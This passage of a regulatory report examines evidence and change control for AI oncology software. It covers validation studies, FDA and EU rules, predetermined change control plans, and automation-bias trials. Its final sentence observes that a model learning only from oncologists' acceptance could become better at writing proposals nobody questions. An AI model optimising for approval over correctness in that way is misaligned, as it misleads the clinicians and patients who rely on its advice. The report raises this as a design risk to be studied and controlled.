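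PREDICT's weaknesses appear in subgroups. It overestimated mortality in patients aged 40 or younger, especially those at high risk, which could lead young women to have treatment they don't need. Within single age groups, the share of patient pairs it ranked correctly fell to between 60% and 69%, because much of its overall accuracy in ranking comes from older people dying sooner.

A new version can also be less accurate for some patients even if it is more accurate on average. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* reports that in 3,015 young Swedish patients, the average error in predicted ten-year mortality fell from 9.8 to 5.1 percentage points. But in Dutch patients over 75, version 2.2 tended to be more accurate than version 3.1, according to *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival in the Dutch breast cancer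 population*.

Errors in one country also do not predict those in another. For Dutch patients over 70, PREDICT somewhat overestimated survival. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool in a large Mainland Chinese breast cancer cohort* found that, among 5,424 patients at one hospital, version 3.0 underestimated five-year survival by 9 percentage points for those over 75. *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0* found that both versions also tended to underestimate survival in 2,980 patients in Japan.

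If F1 used PREDICT's formula, its manufacturer could base most of the clinical evaluation for Dutch and Swedish hospitals on these studies. It would have to warn users about patients under 40 and look for local data before selling the tool elsewhere. The registries can't confirm the benefit F1 displays for each treatment, because doctors chose who got chemotherapy and the patients who received it differed from those who did not. Evidence for that benefit needs to come from randomised trials of the drugs.

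### The closest real product to F2

Artera, an American company, sells software that estimates the risk of distant metastasis from digital images of tumour tissue. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate through the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no similar predecessor on the market. The validation study covered 886 patients at three American sites. The FDA reports that the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk group and 3.3% in the low-risk group, against 8.1% overall. Only 72 of the patients were African American. Among those labelled low-risk, the risk of metastasis was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other patients with the same label. The FDA tells users to take the small number of African American patients into account.

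The FDA later cleared ArteraAI Breast as substantially equivalent to the prostate device. ArteraAI Breast closely resembles F2, since it predicts distant metastasis after breast surgery and uses age, tumour size and nodal status as inputs. However, it also needs tissue images and covers only hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative cancers. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a retrospective study of 1,271 patients diagnosed between 2006 and 2019.

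| Risk group | Patients | Metastases within ten years | Estimated ten-year risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 827 | 15 | 2.8% (1.6% to 4.7%) |
| High | 444 | 57 | 16.6% (12.8% to 21.5%) |
| All | 1,271 | 72 | 7.6% (6.0% to 9.7%) |

The groups clearly differ, but a fifth of the metastases occurred in patients labelled low-risk. One of the three sites supplied 81% of the patients, so the study is also less varied than its size suggests. Only six metastases occurred among African American patients, and the estimated risk in their high-risk group was 6.4%, compared with 20.1% for white patients. Six events are too few to show whether the software overestimates their risk or the difference is due to chance.

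Some patients with a low-risk label had received chemotherapy, which may be why their cancer did not spread. The FDA's summary therefore gives separate results for the 622 low-risk patients who had only hormone treatment, and their ten-year risk was also 2.8%. This is the most useful number in the file for deciding about chemotherapy, though doctors had presumably chosen hormone treatment alone for patients who already looked safe. F2's manufacturer should plan the same analysis.

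The laboratory tests also showed that a borderline patient's risk category could change between scans. Three sites scanned slides from 50 patients on five different days. Scores far from the threshold were stable, but on one scanner a borderline patient was low-risk in 53% of scans and high-risk in 47%. One site always classified her as high-risk and another always as low-risk. F2 uses numbers from a report, so scanner differences don't affect it, but its result could vary in the same way if two pathologists graded a borderline tumour differently.

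The FDA based its finding of a probable benefit for ArteraAI Prostate on analytical and validation studies, not on a trial of whether doctors treated patients better when they had the score. Its authorisation covers only the prognosis, although Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026) shows that the company's commercial prostate test also predicts who will benefit from adding short-term hormone therapy to radiotherapy.

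A patient can have a high risk of recurrence and a cancer that chemotherapy barely affects. So to claim that F2 identifies who benefits from chemotherapy, the manufacturer would need data from a trial that assigned chemotherapy at random, showing that the benefit differed between F2's risk groups.

### What the FDA asks for since January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). That guidance was the FDA's version of an IMDRF text with the same three parts that the MDCG uses. In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, McCarty (2026) writes that the withdrawal seems to fit the agency's recent relaxation of its digital health rules. *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, a newsletter article, criticizes the FDA for not issuing a replacement.

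The withdrawal did not change the law. A manufacturer still has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market or, for a new type, that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In practice, the detail comes from requirements for particular device types and from general guidance on software, benefit and risk, and clinical data. The FDA's lists of guidance used in both ArteraAI decisions do not include the 2017 document, even though it was still in force when the agency authorised the prostate device. The withdrawal therefore probably changes little for products like F2.

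Under the prostate decision, the FDA now requires clinical data for the type of software that analyses images to predict the course of a cancer. The data must come from representative patients, be independent of the data used in development, and include an analysis of relevant subgroups. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail. F2 doesn't analyse images, so these rules wouldn't apply to it directly, but its manufacturer should expect similar demands and ask the FDA for feedback before starting a study.

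### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden went much further than an accuracy study by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

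The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results showed a 44% lower reading workload with AI, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*.

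Headlines about a 12% reduction in interval cancers overstate the result, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded. The best estimate of the absolute difference is about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women.

MASAI is still the strongest evidence in this field because it tested radiologists and software together, on real patients, against the existing service. F2's manufacturer can't easily run a similar trial because F2 predicts ten years ahead. MASAI measured interval cancers, which appear within about two years, and still took from April 2021 to January 2026 to get from its first participant to its final results.

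### Software that proposes treatment

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which also proposed cancer treatments, is a warning for F3. IBM trained it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018, doctors at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru reported that it agreed with their tumour board in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. However, they counted options that Watson listed only "for consideration" as agreement, and the board had reviewed the cases of disagreement a second time, which could only raise the figure. The same year, STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations and training on a small number of invented patients. IBM later dropped the product, and no trial had shown that patients did better with it.

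Researchers still mostly judge language models by how often they agree with a tumour board. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* compared GPT-5.5 with one hospital's board on 86 patients, with eight decisions for each. The model and the board agreed on 90.8% of the 688 decisions, including all those about hormone treatment, radiotherapy and targeted drugs. They disagreed on the other 63, or roughly three for every four patients. Fourteen of these disagreements were about chemotherapy before surgery, a decision much like the one F3 would help with.

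Agreement is lower for other cancers. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found rates of about 60% to 70% for cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. It also points out that a board's decision is not the only correct answer, because it reflects local habits and facts about the patient that a case summary may omit. The board may therefore be wrong whether or not the model's recommendation matches its decision.

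One way round this is to measure how much experts disagree with each other. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios of early breast cancer*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) gave four models 81 questions from an international conference and compared their answers with the experts' votes, allowing for the strength of each consensus. F3's manufacturer could do the same with a panel of oncologists. An answer that no panel member supports is a much better sign of danger than one that a third would choose.

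More elaborate systems let a model call on other tools. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology*, Ferber and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to image analysis and medical databases and tested it on 20 realistic cases. The system reached correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, and its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. But only 75.5% of its guideline citations were accurate. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so these figures are weak evidence of what F3 could do now. Twenty cases are also too few to reveal a rare but dangerous error in any model.

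Prospective studies are few and small. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations With Locally Run Large Language Models*, a board discussed 17 patients as usual and saw drafts from two small models only after deciding. The models' first choice of treatment matched the board's in 35% and 41% of cases. In one case, a draft improved the plan by pointing out a missing examination. This order is worth copying in F3's first clinical study because it prevents a wrong draft from influencing the board's discussion.

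### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

F3 relies on an oncologist to correct its drafts, so its clinical performance is that of the oncologist and the draft together. Good software does not guarantee that the two perform well together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* describes a randomised trial of 50 American physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

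The larger worry is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than most hospitals would tolerate, so the results do not apply directly to clinical practice.

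Software that is rarely wrong can still mislead pathologists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Their diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the software. In the other 12, the software turned a right answer into a wrong one. The pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so the wrong prediction misled them in at least 31% of the cases where it could have.

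A study of a language model that cites its sources gives a similar figure. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions before and after seeing the model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the model's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician switched to the model's answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

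Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the model's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Even so, this is a concern for F3, which shows a guideline passage beside each proposal. A passage that looks relevant but doesn't fit the patient could make a wrong proposal more persuasive. The manufacturer should keep the passages, since citations also helped physicians correct their own mistakes. But it can't count them as a risk control until it has tested them with wrong proposals.

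AI advice can do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements, and correct advice fixed 29 wrong ones. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Training and explanations, the usual remedies for misleading AI advice, are not enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those given correct ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

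*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, provides some evidence on the other side. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were apparently not just copying it. But the trial did not plant errors, so it can't show what those doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

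If 1% of F3's drafts contain a dangerously wrong proposal and oncologists accept a third of its wrong proposals, about 33 patients in 10,000 would be affected. Before release, the manufacturer should measure how often oncologists accept its wrong proposals by giving them fictional cases, some with planted errors, without telling them which.

### How much evidence authorised devices have

Most AI devices reach the market with far less evidence than the MASAI trial provided. Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020, and reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that 126 had only retrospective studies. Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, and found that six reported a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes.

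Europe publishes less about its assessments, so researchers there have to search the literature. In 2021, Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found none for 64 of them. A notified body may have seen unpublished data that a hospital choosing between products has not.

These reviews count what manufacturers reported and don't assess whether the devices work. Many of the devices measure or sort images, and a retrospective study is enough to answer most questions about such devices. The gap in evidence is more serious for software like F2 and F3, whose value depends on how a doctor acts on the output.

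### Trials first or faster access

The argument for requiring more trials before marketing is that accurate software may not benefit patients. Watson's recommendations agreed with doctors', but no trial showed that it helped patients. Chanda and colleagues found that a tool can raise doctors' average accuracy while leading some of them to abandon correct answers, which an accuracy study of the software alone would not reveal. Trials also become harder after launch, because hospitals have already paid for the product, doctors are used to it and the company has little to gain from a disappointing result.

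The case for faster access is that a trial can take longer than the software stays useful. If F2 led to better treatment and cut the recurrence rate from 15% to 14%, a trial would need about 19,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and then ten years of follow-up. By then, new drugs would have made the model obsolete. Meanwhile, doctors would keep using cruder tools to make treatment decisions, and only large companies could afford to compete. Early release with careful monitoring can also reveal problems in groups that a trial would be too small to study.

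Neither argument fits all three functions. F1 does not need a trial, because hundreds of thousands of patients' records already show how well such a formula works. F2 should have a retrospective study in at least 930 patients from new hospitals before release, and a short study of how its labels change oncologists' decisions. Only follow-up after marketing can show its effect on recurrence.

For F3, a randomised trial before release is more necessary and more practical. Its most dangerous errors, such as proposing a drug that a patient's heart can't tolerate, show up in the treatment plan within days. Suppose 4% of plans contain such an error without F3, and the manufacturer hopes F3 will halve that rate. A trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group, which a few large cancer centres could recruit in a year. A manufacturer that considers this trial too demanding should sell F1 and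 F2 first.

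## Changing the software after it is on the market

Clinical evidence applies only to the version the manufacturer tested, but software changes often. Libraries need security fixes, guidelines change, more patient data become available and suppliers withdraw language models. The manufacturer has to control each change internally and decide whether a notified body or the FDA must agree to it before release.

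The European and American systems differ most over retraining. The FDA can authorise future versions of F2 in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The MDR has no equivalent, so the manufacturer will usually have to consult its notified body about each new version.

### The manufacturer's own procedure

Clause 6 of IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to plan maintenance, analyse each proposed change and repeat the development tasks it affects. Clause 8 requires records that link each approved change request to any problem report that prompted it. Clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 covers the whole product and requires the manufacturer to judge how much a change matters for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and legal requirements. The manufacturer must also review, verify and approve the change before putting it into effect, and validate it where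 appropriate.

Suppose the tool reads pathology data with an open-source library, and the volunteers who maintain the library release a new version to fix a security flaw. A developer opens a change request that gives the old and new versions, the reason for the change and its urgency.

The developer then analyses the impact, using the trace records to list everything that depends on the library. That includes the input checker and, through it, all three functions. The release notes also mention "improved handling of empty fields", so the new version may ignore the setting that stops the library from converting missing HER2 results.

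In the risk review, the team checks whether the change creates a hazard, adds a cause of an existing one or weakens a control. Here it could weaken the control for missing HER2 results. A regulatory compliance colleague records whether the change needs outside approval, and why. It's best to settle this before development starts, because an unexpected submission can delay a finished update by months.

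The team then does regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that the change has not broken something that used to work. It reruns the HER2 tests, the comparison of F2's predictions for 500 patients and the system tests. For a spelling correction in the help text, the team could justify running far fewer tests.

At release, the team updates the release records and tells hospitals what has changed. It also keeps the previous version ready to reinstall. In this case, reinstalling it would reopen the security hole, so the plan should name the person who weighs that risk against the risk of keeping the new version.

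Manufacturers have to release some security fixes within days. They can approve a shorter release process for these fixes in advance, with a minimum set of tests, so that staff don't have to decide under pressure which tests to skip.

### Which changes need approval in the EU

Under the MDR, the rule for changes depends on the device's certificate. For a class III device, Annex IX requires the notified body to approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The example tool is in class IIb and has only a QMS certificate, so its manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned "substantial changes" to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. The notified body then decides whether it needs another audit or more documentation.

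The MDR does not define "substantial". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the regulation leaves the management of changes mainly to notified bodies' oversight and manufacturers' quality systems. The contract with the notified body therefore matters a great deal, since it commonly requires the manufacturer to report significant design changes for class IIb devices too. Before signing, the manufacturer should ask for written answers about a few likely cases, such as a retrained model or a new language model.

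The MDR also requires a new device identifier for software if a change affects its original performance, its safety, its intended use or the interpretation of data. Such changes include new or modified algorithms. Bug fixes and security patches count as minor revisions. By that standard, retraining F2 is a major change even if its screens look the same.

Products in the old directive's transition period, which may not change significantly, face a stricter test. The MDCG sets out this test in MDCG 2020-3, which has a main flowchart and sub-charts for different kinds of change. The software chart draws on the MDR's identifier rules, according to *MDCG 2020-3* (SQS), from a Swiss certification body. It classes a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but usually not a security update or the correction of a harmless error. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* explains that after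 a significant change, the device needs full MDR certification before the manufacturer can ship it again.

So a maker that refitted an old survival calculator's formula for modern HER2 drugs would have to stop selling the calculator until it had an MDR certificate. If the calculator already had that certificate, the maker would only have to report the update and perhaps wait for a review. MDCG 2020-3 does not apply to devices certified under the MDR, but its software chart is a reasonable checklist for them.

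### The AI Act's rule on planned changes

From August 2028, F2 and F3 will also have to meet the AI Act's requirement that a high-risk system undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the manufacturer describes F2's retraining in the original technical documentation, it should not count as a substantial modification.

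*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. "We will retrain F2 when new data become available" is probably too vague, while a plan with data rules and acceptance limits should be enough. The Act's concept also has no direct counterpart in the MDR. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, conclude that no EU instrument yet has an equivalent of the PCCP, and that manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and the MDR. An update to F2 could therefore need the notified body's review under the MDR even if it needs no new assessment under the AI Act.

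### The FDA's test for software changes

In the United States, most devices like the example tool reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use.

The FDA's 2017 guide to software changes turns this rule into a series of questions. If a change only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the software to its cleared specification, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and needs no submission. A new 510(k) is likely to be necessary if the change:

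- introduces a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not effectively control
- requires a new or modified control for a situation that could cause significant harm
- could significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the intended use.

The item about controls also applies to some changes that make the tool safer. For example, if the manufacturer adds a check that stops F3 from proposing a drug to patients with heart failure, the change may need a new submission, because a badly designed check could block treatment that a patient needs.

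### What a change control plan contains

With a PCCP, the manufacturer can ask for permission in advance. Congress gave the FDA express power to authorise such plans in December 2022. The agency's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. It keeps the three parts that appeared in the FDA's December 2024 version of the same guidance:

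- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make. It also states whether they will be automatic or manual, and the same for every customer or different from site to site.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way the update reaches users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the others and the combined effect of them all.

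The FDA recommends that the plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting input from another make of equipment, and improving performance in a subgroup that the device already covers. ArteraAI Prostate's authorisation, for example, came with a plan for adding slide scanners. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

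The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it and the manufacturer cannot agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Changing an authorised plan generally requires another submission.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) becomes part of the device's description, so the manufacturer must make updates exactly as the plan specifies. Releasing a significant change that departs from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. The manufacturer can still decide not to make a planned change, or submit it for review in the usual way.

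FDA staff confirmed in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (FDA, 2025), that the law already allows a PCCP for any type of device, not only for AI. Manufacturers therefore do not have to wait for the final version of *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (FDA), a draft that covers devices in general. A manufacturer could include an update of F1's coefficients in a plan, provided it can define the update and its tests in advance.

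### A sample entry for retraining F2

Suppose F2 has been on the market for two years. In that time, the patients who had surgery in two more calendar years have completed ten years of follow-up. The manufacturer wants to add 1,000 of them to the data. An entry in its PCCP could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain F2 on a larger data set. The inputs, patient group, type of model and thresholds of 15% and 25% stay the same |
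| Trigger | 1,000 new patients with complete ten-year follow-up, and at least two years since the last update |
| Training data | The existing training and tuning patients, plus the new patients from the same four hospitals |
| Test data | 2,000 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data: 1,000 from the original clinical study and 1,000 more recent ones |
| Comparison | The retrained model against both the original version and the version now in use |
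| Release | Manual, with the same version for every hospital, after a notice that gives the old and new results |
| Main benefit | Predictions that reflect more recent treatment |
| Main risk | More patients wrongly labelled low-risk, with an effect on F3's drafts |
| If any limit fails | Record the failure and keep the current version |

The acceptance limits are the core of the plan:

| Measure | Limit |
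|---|---|
| Ranking | F2 puts two patients in the right order of risk at least 72% of the time |
| Sensitivity | The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of 4 percentage points or more |
| Specificity | The 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of 3 points or more |
| Calibration | Observed recurrences are between 85% and 115% of the number predicted |
| Low-risk label | The 95% confidence interval for the recurrence rate stays below 4% |
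| Age groups | Sensitivity in any group is no more than 8 points below the original's. Groups with fewer than 40 recurrences keep their existing restrictions |
| Changed labels | No more than 5% of test patients get a different label, and two oncologists review every move to low risk |

The test set contains 300 recurrences. The original model flags 270 of them (90%) and the retrained model flags 267 (89%). Of the 19 patients on whom they disagree, the original flags 11 and the retrained model flags eight. The estimated fall in sensitivity is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8, so the retrained model narrowly meets the sensitivity limit.

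Whether 4 points is the right limit is a clinical judgement. If 15% of patients have a recurrence, a 4-point fall in sensitivity would mean 60 more missed recurrences per 10,000 patients. The manufacturer could set the limit at 2 points, but would then need a much larger test set to distinguish a real decline from chance.

The limit on changed labels matters because a retrained model could be as accurate overall as the old one and still move many patients from high risk to low. The FDA suggests that a protocol address whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. For F2, this information could matter to a patient who is still deciding about chemotherapy when the update arrives.

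The manufacturer may repeat a failed test only if it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital exporting tumour sizes in the wrong unit. It cannot keep retraining and testing the software until one version passes by chance.

The new version can also fail after the current one has become unsafe. The software that Afdideh and colleagues built to manage such decisions treats this combination as its most critical state because there is no safe version to release. The manufacturer should then switch F2 off, so it needs a procedure for doing so at short notice.

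The plan also limits what the manufacturer can claim about the retrained software. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan did not cover prediction, so the company needs a new submission to claim it. Likewise, if the retrained F2 could identify patients who benefit from chemotherapy, the manufacturer could not advertise this under the plan.

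Manufacturers have begun to update products this way. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how it was retrained under a PCCP that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

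### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use PCCPs. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other researchers give different figures. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, counts 22 radiology devices cleared with plans in 2025. Together that makes 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers cannot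 all have been counting the same thing. The FDA's records may partly explain the difference, because its database and the device's own summary disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans in the preprint.

The public summaries of the plans vary in detail. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% listed the planned modifications, 83% described a protocol, 74% explained how the company would notify users and 72% mentioned an impact assessment. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% had one that used changes to the labelling or instructions, but only 30% had one that included contacting users directly. If an update to F2 changed some patients' labels, new instructions alone would be a poor way to tell a busy oncologist.

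The preprint scored the radiology device summaries an average of five on an eight-point scale. Most planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment or improvements to the algorithm. None of the summaries gave triggers for retraining when performance declines. The confidential plans may contain such triggers, but a hospital choosing between products cannot tell whether they do.

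Nobody has established why so few companies use PCCPs. One likely reason is that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it has customers. A start-up may prefer to wait for feedback and submit changes as they arise, particularly if it expects to redesign the product within a year or two.

### Five changes to the example tool

The table shows how five changes would probably fare, assuming the tool has a class IIb MDR certificate and the FDA has authorised it with the sample plan for F2.

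| Change | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Display fix: on small screens, F2's 24% appears as 2% | No approval needed | No new submission, because the fix only restores the cleared specification |
| New guideline content after a drug approval | Usually no approval if the notified body has assessed the procedure for content updates. Report any new safety check | New submission likely if the drug needs a new safety check, unless a PCCP covers it |
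| F2 retrained on two more years of data | Report before release and expect a review | No new submission if F2 meets every limit in the PCCP |
| Supplier retires F3's language model | Report before release and expect a review | New submission likely, unless a PCCP covers the replacement |
| Extension to metastatic disease | New assessment of the intended purpose and clinical evidence | New submission, which a PCCP cannot replace |

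The display fix changes the least code but may be the most urgent for patients, because doctors may already have relied on the wrong figure. The manufacturer doesn't need permission to make the fix but may have to report the fault and the correction to the authorities.

Adding a new drug to the guideline content can require changes to F3's checks, because each drug has its own contraindications. If the drug can damage the liver, F3 needs to check for liver disease as well as heart failure, and the team needs new test cases. US regulators may also approve the drug a year before European regulators do. The manufacturer would then have to keep separate guideline content for each market, or F3 might propose a treatment that a European hospital cannot prescribe. Having F1 estimate the drug's benefit would be a larger change, because the manufacturer would need a new formula and evidence for it.

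To extend the software to metastatic disease, the manufacturer could reuse almost nothing from the original file and would in effect be developing a second product. F1 and F2 estimate what happens after surgery for early cancer, so their outputs would have no meaning for a patient whose cancer has already spread.

### When the supplier retires the model

Replacing F3's model differs from the other changes because the supplier sets the date. Suppose the supplier gives 180 days' notice and the manufacturer needs 90 days to choose and test a replacement. For AI devices cleared through a 510(k) in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days. With a review of that length, the process would take 241 days, so F3 would be unavailable for about two months. In the EU, the gap is harder to predict because notified bodies' review times vary.

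The manufacturer can shorten the gap by testing each new model as soon as the supplier releases it, without waiting for a retirement notice. A better but more expensive option is to have F3 assessed with two models from different suppliers at the start. If one supplier withdraws its model, the manufacturer can switch to the other, which assessors have already examined.

A PCCP for replacing the model would be harder to write than one for retraining F2. The FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, but the replacement may not exist yet. The plan could set tests that any new model must pass, such as missing no contraindications in 300 cases, but those tests reflect the faults of current models. A new model might write more persuasively or fail in ways nobody has thought to test. The FDA is more likely to accept a plan that names a particular second model than one that covers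 any future model.

Suppliers can also alter a model without announcing it. The manufacturer can check for this by running a small set of fixed cases through F3 every night and comparing the drafts with earlier ones. Some variation is normal, but if F3 starts to miss contraindications it always caught before, the manufacturer should switch F3 off and treat the model as a new component.

### What Europe and Britain may allow

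The Commission's reform proposal would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance on certain later changes, an arrangement under the MDR similar to the FDA's PCCP. For F2, one document could then serve as the agreement with the notified body, the PCCP for the FDA and the description of planned changes under the AI Act.

The proposal would help most if notified bodies, whose practices the European Commission finds inconsistent, accepted similar plans for similar products. If one notified body accepts a 4-point fall in sensitivity and another allows only 2, manufacturers have a reason to choose the more lenient one. Publishing a summary of each plan, as the FDA recommends, would at least make such differences visible.

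Great Britain's current rules don't provide for PCCPs. A manufacturer must tell its approved body about substantial changes to its quality system or product range. Since 2022, the government has planned to offer PCCPs as an option in its reformed rules. In 2023, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (FDA) announced joint principles that the MHRA had written with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, planned changes should be limited in scope and supported by evidence, so the sample plan for F2 would be a good starting point in Britain too.

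### Whether models should learn continuously

A continuously learning model updates itself as new data arrive, without waiting for a scheduled release. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 article, argues that traditional approval is unsuited to AI because it assumes the product stays the same. A model that adapts quickly could remain accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

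*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that such a model could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Complaints would also be harder to investigate. If F2 changed every night, the version that advised a patient in March would no longer be running in April, and two hospitals could get different answers for the same woman.

Afdideh and colleagues note that AI devices on the market are generally locked and change only through controlled updates. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, and even for versions that adapt to a single hospital, but suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for these changes.

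Continuous learning suits some tasks much better than others. The outcomes needed to check a prediction of instability in intensive care arrive within hours, but those for F2 take ten years. If F2 learned from early results, its data would include the recurrences that happen soon after surgery but not the later ones, which are common in hormone-sensitive breast cancer.

Retraining F2 on patients whose treatment it influenced could also make it underestimate risk. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of recurrence without chemotherapy. F2 labels them high-risk, they all receive chemotherapy, and only 20% have a recurrence. If the retraining ignores their treatment, F2 will estimate the risk for similar patients at 20% and label them intermediate-risk. Some of them may then not receive the chemotherapy that lowered the earlier patients' risk. The first scheduled retraining largely avoids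 this problem because the added patients had surgery at least ten years ago, before F2 existed. Later retrainings will have to account for treatment explicitly.

F3 would get faster feedback, since oncologists edit its drafts every day. But an unedited draft may mean either that the proposal was right or that the oncologist missed an error. A model that learned from acceptance alone could become better at writing proposals that oncologists don't question.

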